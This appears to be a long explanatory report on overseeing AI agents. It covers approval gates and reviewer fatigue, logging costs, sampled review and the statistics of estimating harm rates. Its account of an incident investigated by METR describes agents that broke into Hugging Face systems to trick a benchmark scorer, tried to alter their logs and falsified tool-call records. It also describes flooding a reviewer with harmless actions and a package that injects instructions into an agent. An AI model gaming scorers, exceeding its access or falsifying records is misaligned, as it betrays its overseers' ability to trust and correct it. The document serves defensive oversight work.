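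Telling people to concentrate probably won't stop them from missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of these misses to drifting attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that the bursts partly made people more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one.

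These experiments apply to agents only by analogy, because reading a shell command is different from looking for a knife in an X-ray. But harmful actions may be far rarer than the experiments' targets. In the example deployment, one call in 20,000 is harmful, whereas one image in 100 contained a target in Wolfe's experiment.

Over time, supervising an agent can erode the skills that supervision depends on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on. This leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who has stopped writing database commands will find it harder to notice a mistake in one the agent writes.

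### Can more approvals make a system less safe?

If attention runs out, each unnecessary request leaves less of it for the request that matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this into a simple model. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

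C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review perfectly. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. If this reviewer checks all 100, the chance of catching it is about 56%. If the guard sends only the 25 most suspicious actions, the reviewer stays fully reliable and catches the dangerous one whenever the guard includes it. Sending fewer requests is therefore safer if the guard includes the dangerous action more than 56% of the time. A guard that chose at random would include it only 25% of the time, so the company would do better to send everything.

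Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. The smallest share of dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64–72% of actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

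An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

None of this measures how real reviewers perform. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, labelled all 125 actions alone, and chose mostly hard cases. Turan used language models playing three kinds of reviewer to estimate how much people would disagree about risk. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. Turan presents the result as a reason to run a human study.

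Results from Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on Turan's curve. The share of dangerous commands they caught fell from 17% to 5%, which supports the assumption that reliability drops as the number of prompts rises. But Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. If even a fresh reviewer catches only about one dangerous command in six, reducing the number of requests won't make the gate reliable. It would be better for the guard to block a suspicious action than to ask about it.

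One person may also supervise several agents at once, which uses up that person's capacity faster. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that oversight can saturate before people can intervene.

### What one approval costs

The most visible cost is the reviewer's time. Yan's participants spent an average of about 8 seconds per action, and those who saw the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16.3 seconds. At $60 an hour, those reviews cost $0.13 and $0.27 each. At 16.3 seconds per call, approving all one million monthly calls in the example deployment would take about 4,500 hours and cost $272,000, more than the $200,000 of harm it was meant to prevent.

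Participants in these experiments were already looking at the screen. A working developer may be writing an email when the request arrives, and has to notice the request, work out what the agent was doing, and later pick up the email again. If that takes an extra minute, it costs $1, nearly four times as much as the decision itself.

The agent is idle while it waits for approval. If an hour's delay costs the company $10, a three-minute wait costs $0.50, but it costs nothing if the result isn't needed until morning. A long wait can also outlast the provider's cache, so the model has to reprocess the agent's history at full price. At the prices assumed earlier, rereading 50,000 tokens would cost $0.10 instead of $0.01.

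Ignoring the cache, one approval costs about $1.77. The 16.3 seconds is the only measured input to that estimate. The table shows what share of requests must be harmful for the gate to save more than it costs, if each harmful action costs $4,000. It uses recall from the two studies and accounts for the longer reading time on the screen with linked steps.

| Source of the recall figure | Recall | Cost per approval | Break-even rate of harm |
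|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $1.77 | 1 in 310 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | $1.77 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked steps | 76% | $2.05 | 1 in 1,500 |

These rates are about 14 to 65 times the one in 20,000 assumed for the example deployment, so a gate needs to cover actions much riskier than average. The lower two rows are probably optimistic, because half of the requests in that experiment were harmful. They also leave out the cost of mistaken refusals, which would add roughly $0.40 to $0.70 per request if each such refusal cost $5.

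The size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. If an action could cause $1 million of damage, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful requests would be worth asking when one request in 77,000 is harmful.

Some of these costs are lost output. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users of the mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). More productive developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode. But if fewer interruptions accounted for a fifth of the difference, a developer paid $60 an hour would produce nearly $500 worth of extra work a month.

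### Replacing most approvals

The simplest remedy is to let an automated check decide and keep people for the exceptions. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's study, in which adding a person to the classifier caught almost nothing extra. An automatic refusal also costs less, at an assumed $0.25 compared with $1.77 for an approval, and it doesn't get worse after 50 prompts. The method in *Shall We Approve?* has a model predict what a command would do in the agent's current workspace, then judge whether those effects fit the user's request. In tests on dangerous tasks paired with safe versions that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, the method blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

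Automated checks also miss some attacks. Willison describes a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. Most people would probably approve the command too. Willison is looking for a way to run agents productively without access to data or tools that could do damage, because frontier models have proved so good at getting through firewalls when they treat the source of their instructions as trusted.

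Another option is for agents to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo or could do serious damage. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Limiting requests in this way also makes harmful actions a larger share of what people review, which should reduce the effect that Wolfe found.

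Users may not write the list well. In a third group of Yan's study, people chose "always allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than people who had no rules. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully reliable. An organisation would probably do better to decide the obvious cases centrally and prompt users only about the doubtful ones.

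People could also review an agent's plan, which replaces many small decisions with one that they seem to take seriously. This should help most with misunderstandings, the most common reason developers in Wu and colleagues' study gave for stepping in. But the agent can depart from an approved plan, and a prompt injection may arrive halfway through the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan. A company that relies on plans therefore also needs to check the agent's actions against them.

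### Designing the gate around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues mainly blame how companies build oversight, not the people who do it. They propose many changes to both the software and the job. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or examine a finished batch of related changes together instead of approving each one. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit when the output is approved. Software could track whether review times are falling while approval rates stay constant.

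This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how much any of these changes would help, but other studies support some more than others. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports giving reviewers the relevant history. Slowing people down and having them work in pairs both failed in Wolfe's searches, which is a reason to doubt that a compulsory delay or an extra approver would achieve much alone. Planting known errors in the agent's requests and checking whether the reviewer catches them is the proposal closest to what did work in those searches. Planting the errors in a burst, with immediate feedback, would be closer still.

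Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that a reviewer who knows about the timing can simply wait before clicking, and that users may dislike software that makes them think harder. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind.

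### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

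The rules, as summarized, don't require a person to approve every action, so a company could give its overseers these abilities with fewer, better-chosen prompts. An approval button alone seems a weak way to meet the rules, because someone who clicks it out of habit isn't staying alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules set out what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision.

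A company can measure how often its own reviewers stop dangerous requests by planting harmless copies of such requests. Even 20 would be informative. If the reviewers stopped only three, their true recall would probably be below about 36%, and the company would know it couldn't rely on the gate.

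## What do action logs contribute, and what do they cost to keep?

Action logs help a company find the cause of a problem it has already noticed, repair the damage or look for similar cases, but keeping a log does not by itself detect problems. In the example deployment, storing a year of records costs about a dollar a month, but searching, protecting and reading them costs far more.

### What a log is worth

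A log's value is the expected number of times the company will need it, multiplied by the average loss it avoids each time.

The small classifier in the example lets 10 harmful calls through each month. Suppose employees or customers notice five of them, and the log saves $1,000 each time because the company finds the cause sooner and repairs more of the damage. Suppose there is also a one-in-60 chance each month of a serious incident in which the log would save $300,000. The log then saves $5,000 a month on the noticed calls and, on average, $5,000 a month on serious incidents. All these figures are assumptions. The log also contains the other five harmful calls, but it saves nothing on those because nobody knows to look for them.

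After-the-fact checks and sampled review also rely on the log, so a company that already keeps one for investigations can add either without paying for the records again. But it should not count the harm they catch twice, once for the log and once for the check or review that used it.

### What to record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and it has draft conventions for generative AI. It logs each operation, such as a model call or the execution of a tool, in a record called a span, which has a start time, an end time and named fields. Spans nest, so an investigator can follow a session from the user's request down to a single command. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields such as the agent's name and version.

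The table applies these conventions to the branch deletion described earlier.

| Information | What an investigator could learn from it | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and standing instructions | Whether the user wanted remote branches deleted | Off by default |
| Tool name | That the agent used the shell | Recommended |
| Tool arguments | The exact command and pattern | Off by default |
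| Tool result | Which branches existed and which ones the server deleted | Off by default |
| Agent and model, with versions | Which configuration needs fixing | Included where available |
| Permissions and approvals | Whose access the agent used and who allowed the command | No field in the tool-call span |

With the default settings, the log would record that the agent ran a shell command at a certain time without an error. It wouldn't contain the command or the branch names, so it would be little help in restoring the branches. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then look up timings and errors without access to customers' messages.

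A company that keeps only the agent's final outputs loses even more. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, describes a request that succeeds in 4.2 seconds and involves five model calls. In the third call, the agent picks the wrong tool and gets outdated information, which it then summarises accurately. The final answer looks fine, and nothing in it shows that the third call went wrong.

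The format is still changing. TrueFoundry, another vendor, says the conventions are in development and advises companies to track which version they use. Sentry's guide labels model calls with an operation name that isn't on OpenTelemetry's list, so a search written for one company's records could miss another's.

### What OpenAI's logs revealed

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what investigators can do with good records after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the agents' activity, almost all from the week of 7–13 July.

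The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

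The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder had reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive to trick the scorer. The agents' recorded reasoning was much stronger evidence of that motive than their actions alone would have been.

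The investigators depended on what OpenAI chose to give them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The larger set led METR to expand and revise its report substantially. Until then, the investigators had thought that a leading agent's name referred to a phase of a project. A search for known signs of an incident tends to find the parts that people already understand, so a company should keep enough of its logs to search again once investigators know what else to look for.

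The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within its time and computing limits. METR estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 calls. METR also never learned why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

### Missing and falsified records

METR also measured how complete its records were. It drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, so the records covered only a little over 90% of that activity.

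Any company can run a similar test by drawing 100 deletions from a code server's own records and counting how many appear in the agents' log. If all 100 do, the log probably misses fewer than 3% of such deletions. The test is most useful for finding whole categories of missing work, such as work by the subagents that Anthropic's monitoring once left out.

An agent that can alter its own log can remove the evidence a company needs most. The OpenAI agents had a reason to try because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. Some considered or tried changing the logs inside their own environments, but OpenAI kept the authoritative transcripts elsewhere. METR saw no successful edits to those transcripts but couldn't rule them out.

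METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, where the record showed one command while a different one ran. The agents had tampered with the system that executed their commands, so false entries reached the log even though the agents couldn't edit it. The falsified calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries might have escaped notice.

The company therefore needs to store the log out of the agent's reach, but it also needs records from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the database that receives a command or the gateway that handles network traffic. In the branch example, the code server's list of deletions would be better evidence than the agent's account of what it ran.

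### Storage is the cheap part

If each session in the example deployment contains 50,000 tokens, as in the earlier calculation of monitoring costs, and each token takes four bytes, the text comes to 200 kilobytes. Another two kilobytes per call for times, identifiers and formatting doubles that to 400 kilobytes per session, or 4 gigabytes a month for 10,000 sessions. At an assumed $0.025 per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for ordinary storage, storing a year of records costs $1.20 a month.

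Logging the same messages repeatedly can greatly increase storage. OpenTelemetry's optional field for a model's input holds the chat history sent to the model. If the company saves that field with each of 100 model calls, earlier messages are saved again each time, and the monthly volume rises from 4 to about 103 gigabytes. Storing each message once avoids this increase.

The next table adds three assumed costs. Indexing, which makes the records searchable, costs $2 per gigabyte. An engineer spends one day a month maintaining the log and matching its records with those of other systems. Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak that would cost $1 million.

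| Monthly cost | Each message stored once | Full history stored with every model call |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a year of records | $1.20 | $31 |
| Indexing new records | $8 | $206 |
| Engineer's time | $480 | $480 |
| Expected loss from leaks | $83 | $83 |
| Total | About $570 | About $800 |

Either version costs much less than the $10,000 a month the log is worth under the earlier assumptions. If the log saved only $1,000 each time and the company needed it once every two months, it would be worth $500 a month, slightly less than it costs.

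Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing a complete log becomes impractical for a bank whose agents take on new clients. They give no prices, but storage is clearly not the obstacle for a company the size of the one in the example. Even a bank with 1,000 times as many sessions would pay about $1,200 a month to store a year of them. Their argument is stronger on processing, and on a separate problem they raise, that several firms hold the records and don't share them.

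If a bank's agent uses one firm's model and another firm's software, investigating it might require the model provider's record of a request, the software vendor's record of the tool call and the bank's record of what changed in the customer's account. Matching these records is simple if all three contain the same session and call identifiers. Otherwise somebody has to persuade the other firms to hand over their records, then match them by time and content. A company is better off settling access and identifiers before it signs a contract, when it has more bargaining power than it would after an incident.

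### What it costs to read the records

Having a model read every session in the example once would cost about $1,000 a month at the token prices assumed earlier, nearly twice the cost of keeping the log. A serious investigation can cost far more per session. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. This is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to analysing the message board. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens (METR says only that they often ran to many millions), storing them all would cost about 65 cents a month at the assumed storage price.

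Even with that budget, the investigators couldn't read the transcripts carefully themselves and had to rely on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found errors in it, including invented differences between two datasets, and expects that others remain. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR says it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model. The basic counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of particular agents' motives, which are harder to verify.

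### How long to keep them

A company can keep logs of every session for a short time, then delete all but those that a monitor flagged and a random sample of the rest. The wait before deletion should be long enough for most problems to be discovered. The flagged logs help with investigations, and if someone reviews the random sample, the company can estimate what its monitors miss.

The company has to wait until a session ends before deciding which records to keep. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span (the record of one operation) to help a program decide whether to keep it. For a tool call, the only field listed is the type of operation, so a decision at that stage can't depend on the command, its result or a later flag.

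A company should also keep or delete whole sessions rather than individual tool calls. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network monitoring, where companies might log one packet in 1,000. If a company kept one tool call in 1,000, it would lose the sequence of calls that explains an agent's action. Keeping one session in 1,000 would preserve that sequence, but the company would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of still having the session it needed.

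The company in the example could keep all session logs for 90 days, then only those of flagged sessions and 5% of the others until they are a year old. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about a third of 100-call sessions would contain at least one flag, so the company would keep about 36% of sessions after the first 90 days. It would delete about six of the ten sessions a month in which the check missed a harmful call, so it could not investigate them if somebody noticed the damage later.

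In return, the company would hold about half as much data and save less than 60 cents a month on storage. Privacy is a better reason to delete sessions than this small saving, because each deleted session removes personal data that could leak. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log's format to include rules from the start about what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it. The company could also use a second check to clear false alarms before the 90 days end, so that it could delete many more sessions and still keep the suspicious ones.

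### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system operates. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period.

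Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that postpones them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.
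- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety legislation covers.

Dumbris (2026), in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved*, points out that the delay doesn't change the timetables of other EU laws, including DORA, which covers digital resilience in finance, and NIS2, which covers cybersecurity.

Once the rules apply to a high-risk agent, such as one that screens job applicants, its deployer should keep every session for at least six months. Deleting unflagged sessions after 90 days would probably breach the rules' six-month minimum. At the example's volume, storing six months of records would cost about 60 cents a month.

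## What can sampled human review find?

A company can read a sample of finished sessions to catch cases of harm or to estimate how often its agents cause harm. A small random sample catches few cases because almost every session goes unread. It is more useful for estimating the rate, though showing that harm is very rare takes thousands of reviews.

### Catching individual cases

Suppose the company in the example deployment has no other monitoring, and its reviewers read 100 of the month's 10,000 sessions, chosen at random. Fifty of the 10,000 are harmful. Each review costs $20 (20 minutes at $60 an hour), and reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they read. All these figures are assumptions.

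A harmful session has a 1% chance of reaching a reviewer, who then has a 70% chance of recognising it, so the chance of a find is 0.7% for each one. With 50 harmful sessions, the company can expect 0.35 finds a month. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.007)⁵⁰ ≈ 30%

The reviews cost $2,000, or about $5,700 per harmful session found, while a harmful session costs $4,000. Reading more sessions doesn't improve this ratio. Reading all 10,000 would cost $200,000 and find 35 harmful sessions, with losses of $140,000. Even if the company could reverse every loss it found, random reading would pay for itself only if more than one session in 140 were harmful, and here the rate is one in 200.

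This leaves out what the company learns from finding a harmful session. Suppose 10 of the 50 harmful sessions have the same cause, such as a badly worded standing instruction, and nobody would otherwise notice it for six months. One month of reviews has about a 7% chance of finding one of these ten. If that one session is enough to identify the cause, fixing it prevents $240,000 of harm, so the 7% chance is worth about $16,000, or eight times the cost of the reviews. The six-month delay is the weakest assumption, because somebody would often notice a fault that costs $40,000 a month much sooner.

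### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of sessions is harmful, the chance that n random sessions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

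By this rule, 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is probably below 1%. In the example, 0.5% of sessions are harmful and reviewers recognise 70% of them, so reviewers checking 300 sessions would find no harmful ones about 35% of the time, even though the company is losing $200,000 a month.

To show that the rate of harmful sessions is below one in 10,000, the company would need to review about 30,000 sessions and find no harmful ones. That would mean reviewing every session for three months, at a cost of $600,000, and it assumes reviewers catch every harmful session. If they recognise only 70% of them, the company would need about 43,000 reviews with no harmful sessions found, at a cost of roughly $860,000.

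Finding a few harmful sessions still leaves the estimate of the harm rate imprecise. If reviewers find three in a sample of 300, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, or from about 34 to 290 harmful sessions a month.

The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends on how many transcripts people read, and hardly at all on how many there are. Companies with more traffic therefore don't need to read more to estimate the rate of harm equally well, but even a low rate can mean many harmful transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The 50 or so that people read were flagged by monitors, so they don't show how much the monitors miss. If Anthropic instead read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing harmful, it could conclude only that fewer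 than about one in 870 was harmful. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow more than 50,000 harmful ones.

### Reading the riskiest sessions first

The example's blocking check stops 40 of the 50 harmful calls, which leaves 10 harmful sessions among 10,000. Reviewers who choose sessions at random would read about 1,000 for each harmful one. Suppose instead that they start with the 500 unflagged sessions with the highest risk scores, and that these contain 6 of the 10. They would then read about 83 sessions for each harmful one.

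If reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they read, finding one costs about $28,600 when they read at random and $2,400 when they use the ranking. Reading all 500 sessions would cost $10,000 and turn up about four harmful ones. The review pays for itself if the company can still prevent at least 60% of the loss when a reviewer finds the problem.

The result depends on how well the scores identify harm that the check missed. If the scores were unrelated to that harm, the top 500 would contain only half a harmful session on average. The check's own scores may not help much, because it probably gave low scores to many of the sessions it missed. Most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined came from wrongly assumed permission, so a ranking based on danger alone might do better. The company could also rank sessions higher if the agent had access to a production database or if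 the user complained afterwards.

When harm is extremely rare, software has to do nearly all the searching. While investigating security incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. If each incident took up one transcript, a person reading at random would have to review about 120 million transcripts, on average, to find one.

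An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. A targeted search can find harm only where somebody has thought to look, so a company should keep some of its reviews random.

### Correcting for an uneven sample

Reading the riskiest sessions first makes harm look more common than it is. The company can correct for this if it knows each session's sampling probability, s, which is the chance that reviewers would read it. Each harmful session that reviewers find then counts as 1/s sessions:

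estimated number of harmful sessions = sum of 1/s over all finds

Suppose the company has a budget for 500 reviews. It reviews 250 sessions drawn at random from the 500 with the highest scores, and 250 drawn at random from the rest. For the table, suppose also that reviewers recognise all harm in the sessions they review, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Highest-scored sessions | All other sessions |
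|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Harmful sessions | 6 | 4 |
| Reviews | 250 | 250 |
| Sampling probability | 50% | 2.6% |
| Weight of each find | 2 | 38 |
| Expected finds | 3 | 0.105 |
| Expected weighted total | 6 | 4 |

Without weights, finding about 3.1 harmful sessions in 500 reviews would give an estimate of 62 among the 10,000. With weights, the estimate averages 10, the correct number. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) uses the same principle to estimate the recall of a program that detects certain behaviour in agents' traces. It weights each group of sampled cases by the size of the group they came from.

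The weighted estimate is right on average but varies a lot from month to month. In most months, reviewers find nothing among the other sessions, and the estimate is around 6. Each find there raises it by 38. The standard error is about 12, compared with 14 for a purely random sample of 500. Risk-weighted sampling gives the company six times as many finds but only a slightly better estimate of the total. Averaging over a year reduces the standard error to below 4.

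The correction works only if every session has some chance of review. If reviewers read only the top 500, weighting cannot account for the four harmful sessions outside that group. The company should also record each session's probability of review when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to reconstruct these probabilities after it changes how it calculates the scores.

### Combining human and model labels

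A model can label every session for much less than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the model's overall figure:

estimated rate = model's rate on all sessions + (human rate − model's rate on the sessions people read)

Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator".

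Suppose the company wants to know how often its agents exceed their instructions in minor ways. A model reads all 10,000 sessions for about $1,000 and marks 6% of them. People read a random sample of 400 and mark 20, or 5%, while the model marks 22 of the same 400, or 5.5%. The model's rate is half a percentage point too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 sessions is 6% minus 0.5 points, or 5.5%.

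If the model and the reviewers disagree on only 6 of the 400 sessions, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. The company would need about 1,100 human reviews to get the same precision without the model, so $1,000 of model reading replaces about $14,000 of human reading. But if the model wrongly marks 14 of the 400 and misses 2, the method improves precision only as much as about 50 extra human reviews, which would also cost about $1,000.

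*Hippo* (2026) reports an audit that checked whether 200 apparent successes by web-browsing agents were genuine or lucky. A model agreed with the human verdict in 183 of 194 cases. At that accuracy, with a similar mix of cases and plenty of model labels, each human label would be as informative as about four used without the model. That is probably optimistic, because the comparison left out the runs on which the two human reviewers disagreed. Agreement also fell to 85% on tasks that used a map site, so a company can't assume that a correction it measured for the model's errors on one kind of work applies to another.

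The rule of three still applies to prediction-powered inference. Suppose 10 of a month's 10,000 sessions are harmful and the model misses four of them. A random sample of 400 sessions has only about a 15% chance of including any of those four. If it includes none, the company has no evidence that the model misses anything, and the usual formula gives a margin of error that is too small. The company can conclude only that the model probably misses harm in less than 0.75% of all sessions, which could still be 75 a month. The method is therefore more useful for common, minor problems than for rare disasters.

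### Testing the reviewers

So far the example has mostly assumed that reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they read. A company can measure the true figure by planting known harmful sessions, much as airports test screeners with fictitious weapons (threat image projection).

If reviewers caught 42 of 60 planted sessions, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of 57–80%. The reading would cost $1,200, but the test would take a year if the company planted five sessions for every 100 real ones. Planting at that rate would also raise the share of harmful sessions in the reviewers' pile from 0.1% to about 5%. Rare targets are easier to miss, so the measured rate would overstate the share reviewers catch in ordinary work without planted sessions. This problem largely disappears if the company never stops planting sessions, because the test conditions become the normal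 ones. The company also has to use the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2016 report in which the US Government Accountability Office urged the airport security agency to collect complete test data and use it to improve screeners' training.

The planted sessions should pass through the same filters and automated summaries as real ones. Otherwise the test won't count harm that a filter discards or a summary makes look harmless. Pistillo and colleagues also mention a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That trial was about research decisions, but a summary that wrongly describes a session as harmless could influence a reviewer in a similar way.

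Double reading, in which two people independently review the same sessions, gives an estimate of how many harmful sessions they missed and needs no planted cases. Suppose Ana identifies 12 harmful sessions, Ben identifies 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ana found 8 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she recognises 80% of harmful sessions, and Ben found 8 of Ana's 12, or 67%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. This assumes that their misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, their lists overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the true total is higher.

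Two reviewers find more harm in a random sample if they read different sessions than if they both read the same ones. If each recognises 70% of harm, together they catch 91% of the harm in 100 sessions that both read, but they find about 50% more harm in total if each reads a different 100. A company should therefore have a small share of sessions read twice to check its reviewers, and spend the rest of the budget on unread sessions.

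### How often do reviewers agree?

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harm. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In three 2026 papers, pairs of people judged agents' traces, and their agreement varied widely. In *TraceDance* (2026), people checked whether traces showed the behaviour that an automated system had selected them for. The paper's kappa is calculated here from its published counts.

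| Paper | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hippo* | Was the success genuine or lucky? | 195 of 200 | 0.95 |
| *TraceDance* | Does the trace show the stated behaviour? | 89 of 100 | About 0.4 |
| *What the Trace Shows* | Which value did the agent carry forward? | 32 of 35 | Not stated |
| *What the Trace Shows* | Did the agent quietly replace a value? | 24 of 42 | 0.17 |

The *TraceDance* result shows why raw agreement can mislead. Both people said yes in 84 of the 100 cases and no in 5. When nearly every answer is yes, two people will usually agree even if they answer at random in those proportions. The same happens in sampled review, where nearly every answer is "harmless" and two reviewers who never flagged anything would agree perfectly.

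*What the Trace Shows* asked two questions about the same kind of event, and people agreed much more on the factual one. To decide whether a replacement was "quiet", they had to judge how openly the agent had acknowledged an error, and some steps contained no text to judge by. A company that asks reviewers "Did the agent overreach?" will probably get an estimate that depends on who the reviewers are. "Did the agent delete anything the user hadn't named?" is narrower but should produce more consistent answers.

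One way to handle disagreement is to keep only the cases on which both people agree, as Yang and colleagues did for the loophole examples in their benchmark. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the doubtful cases, which are probably the hardest for a monitor. Dropping them could also bias an estimate of how often harm occurs. For such an estimate, the company would do better to have a third person decide the doubtful cases, or to publish a range, with those cases counted as harmless at the low end and as harmful at the high end.

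### How much can people read?

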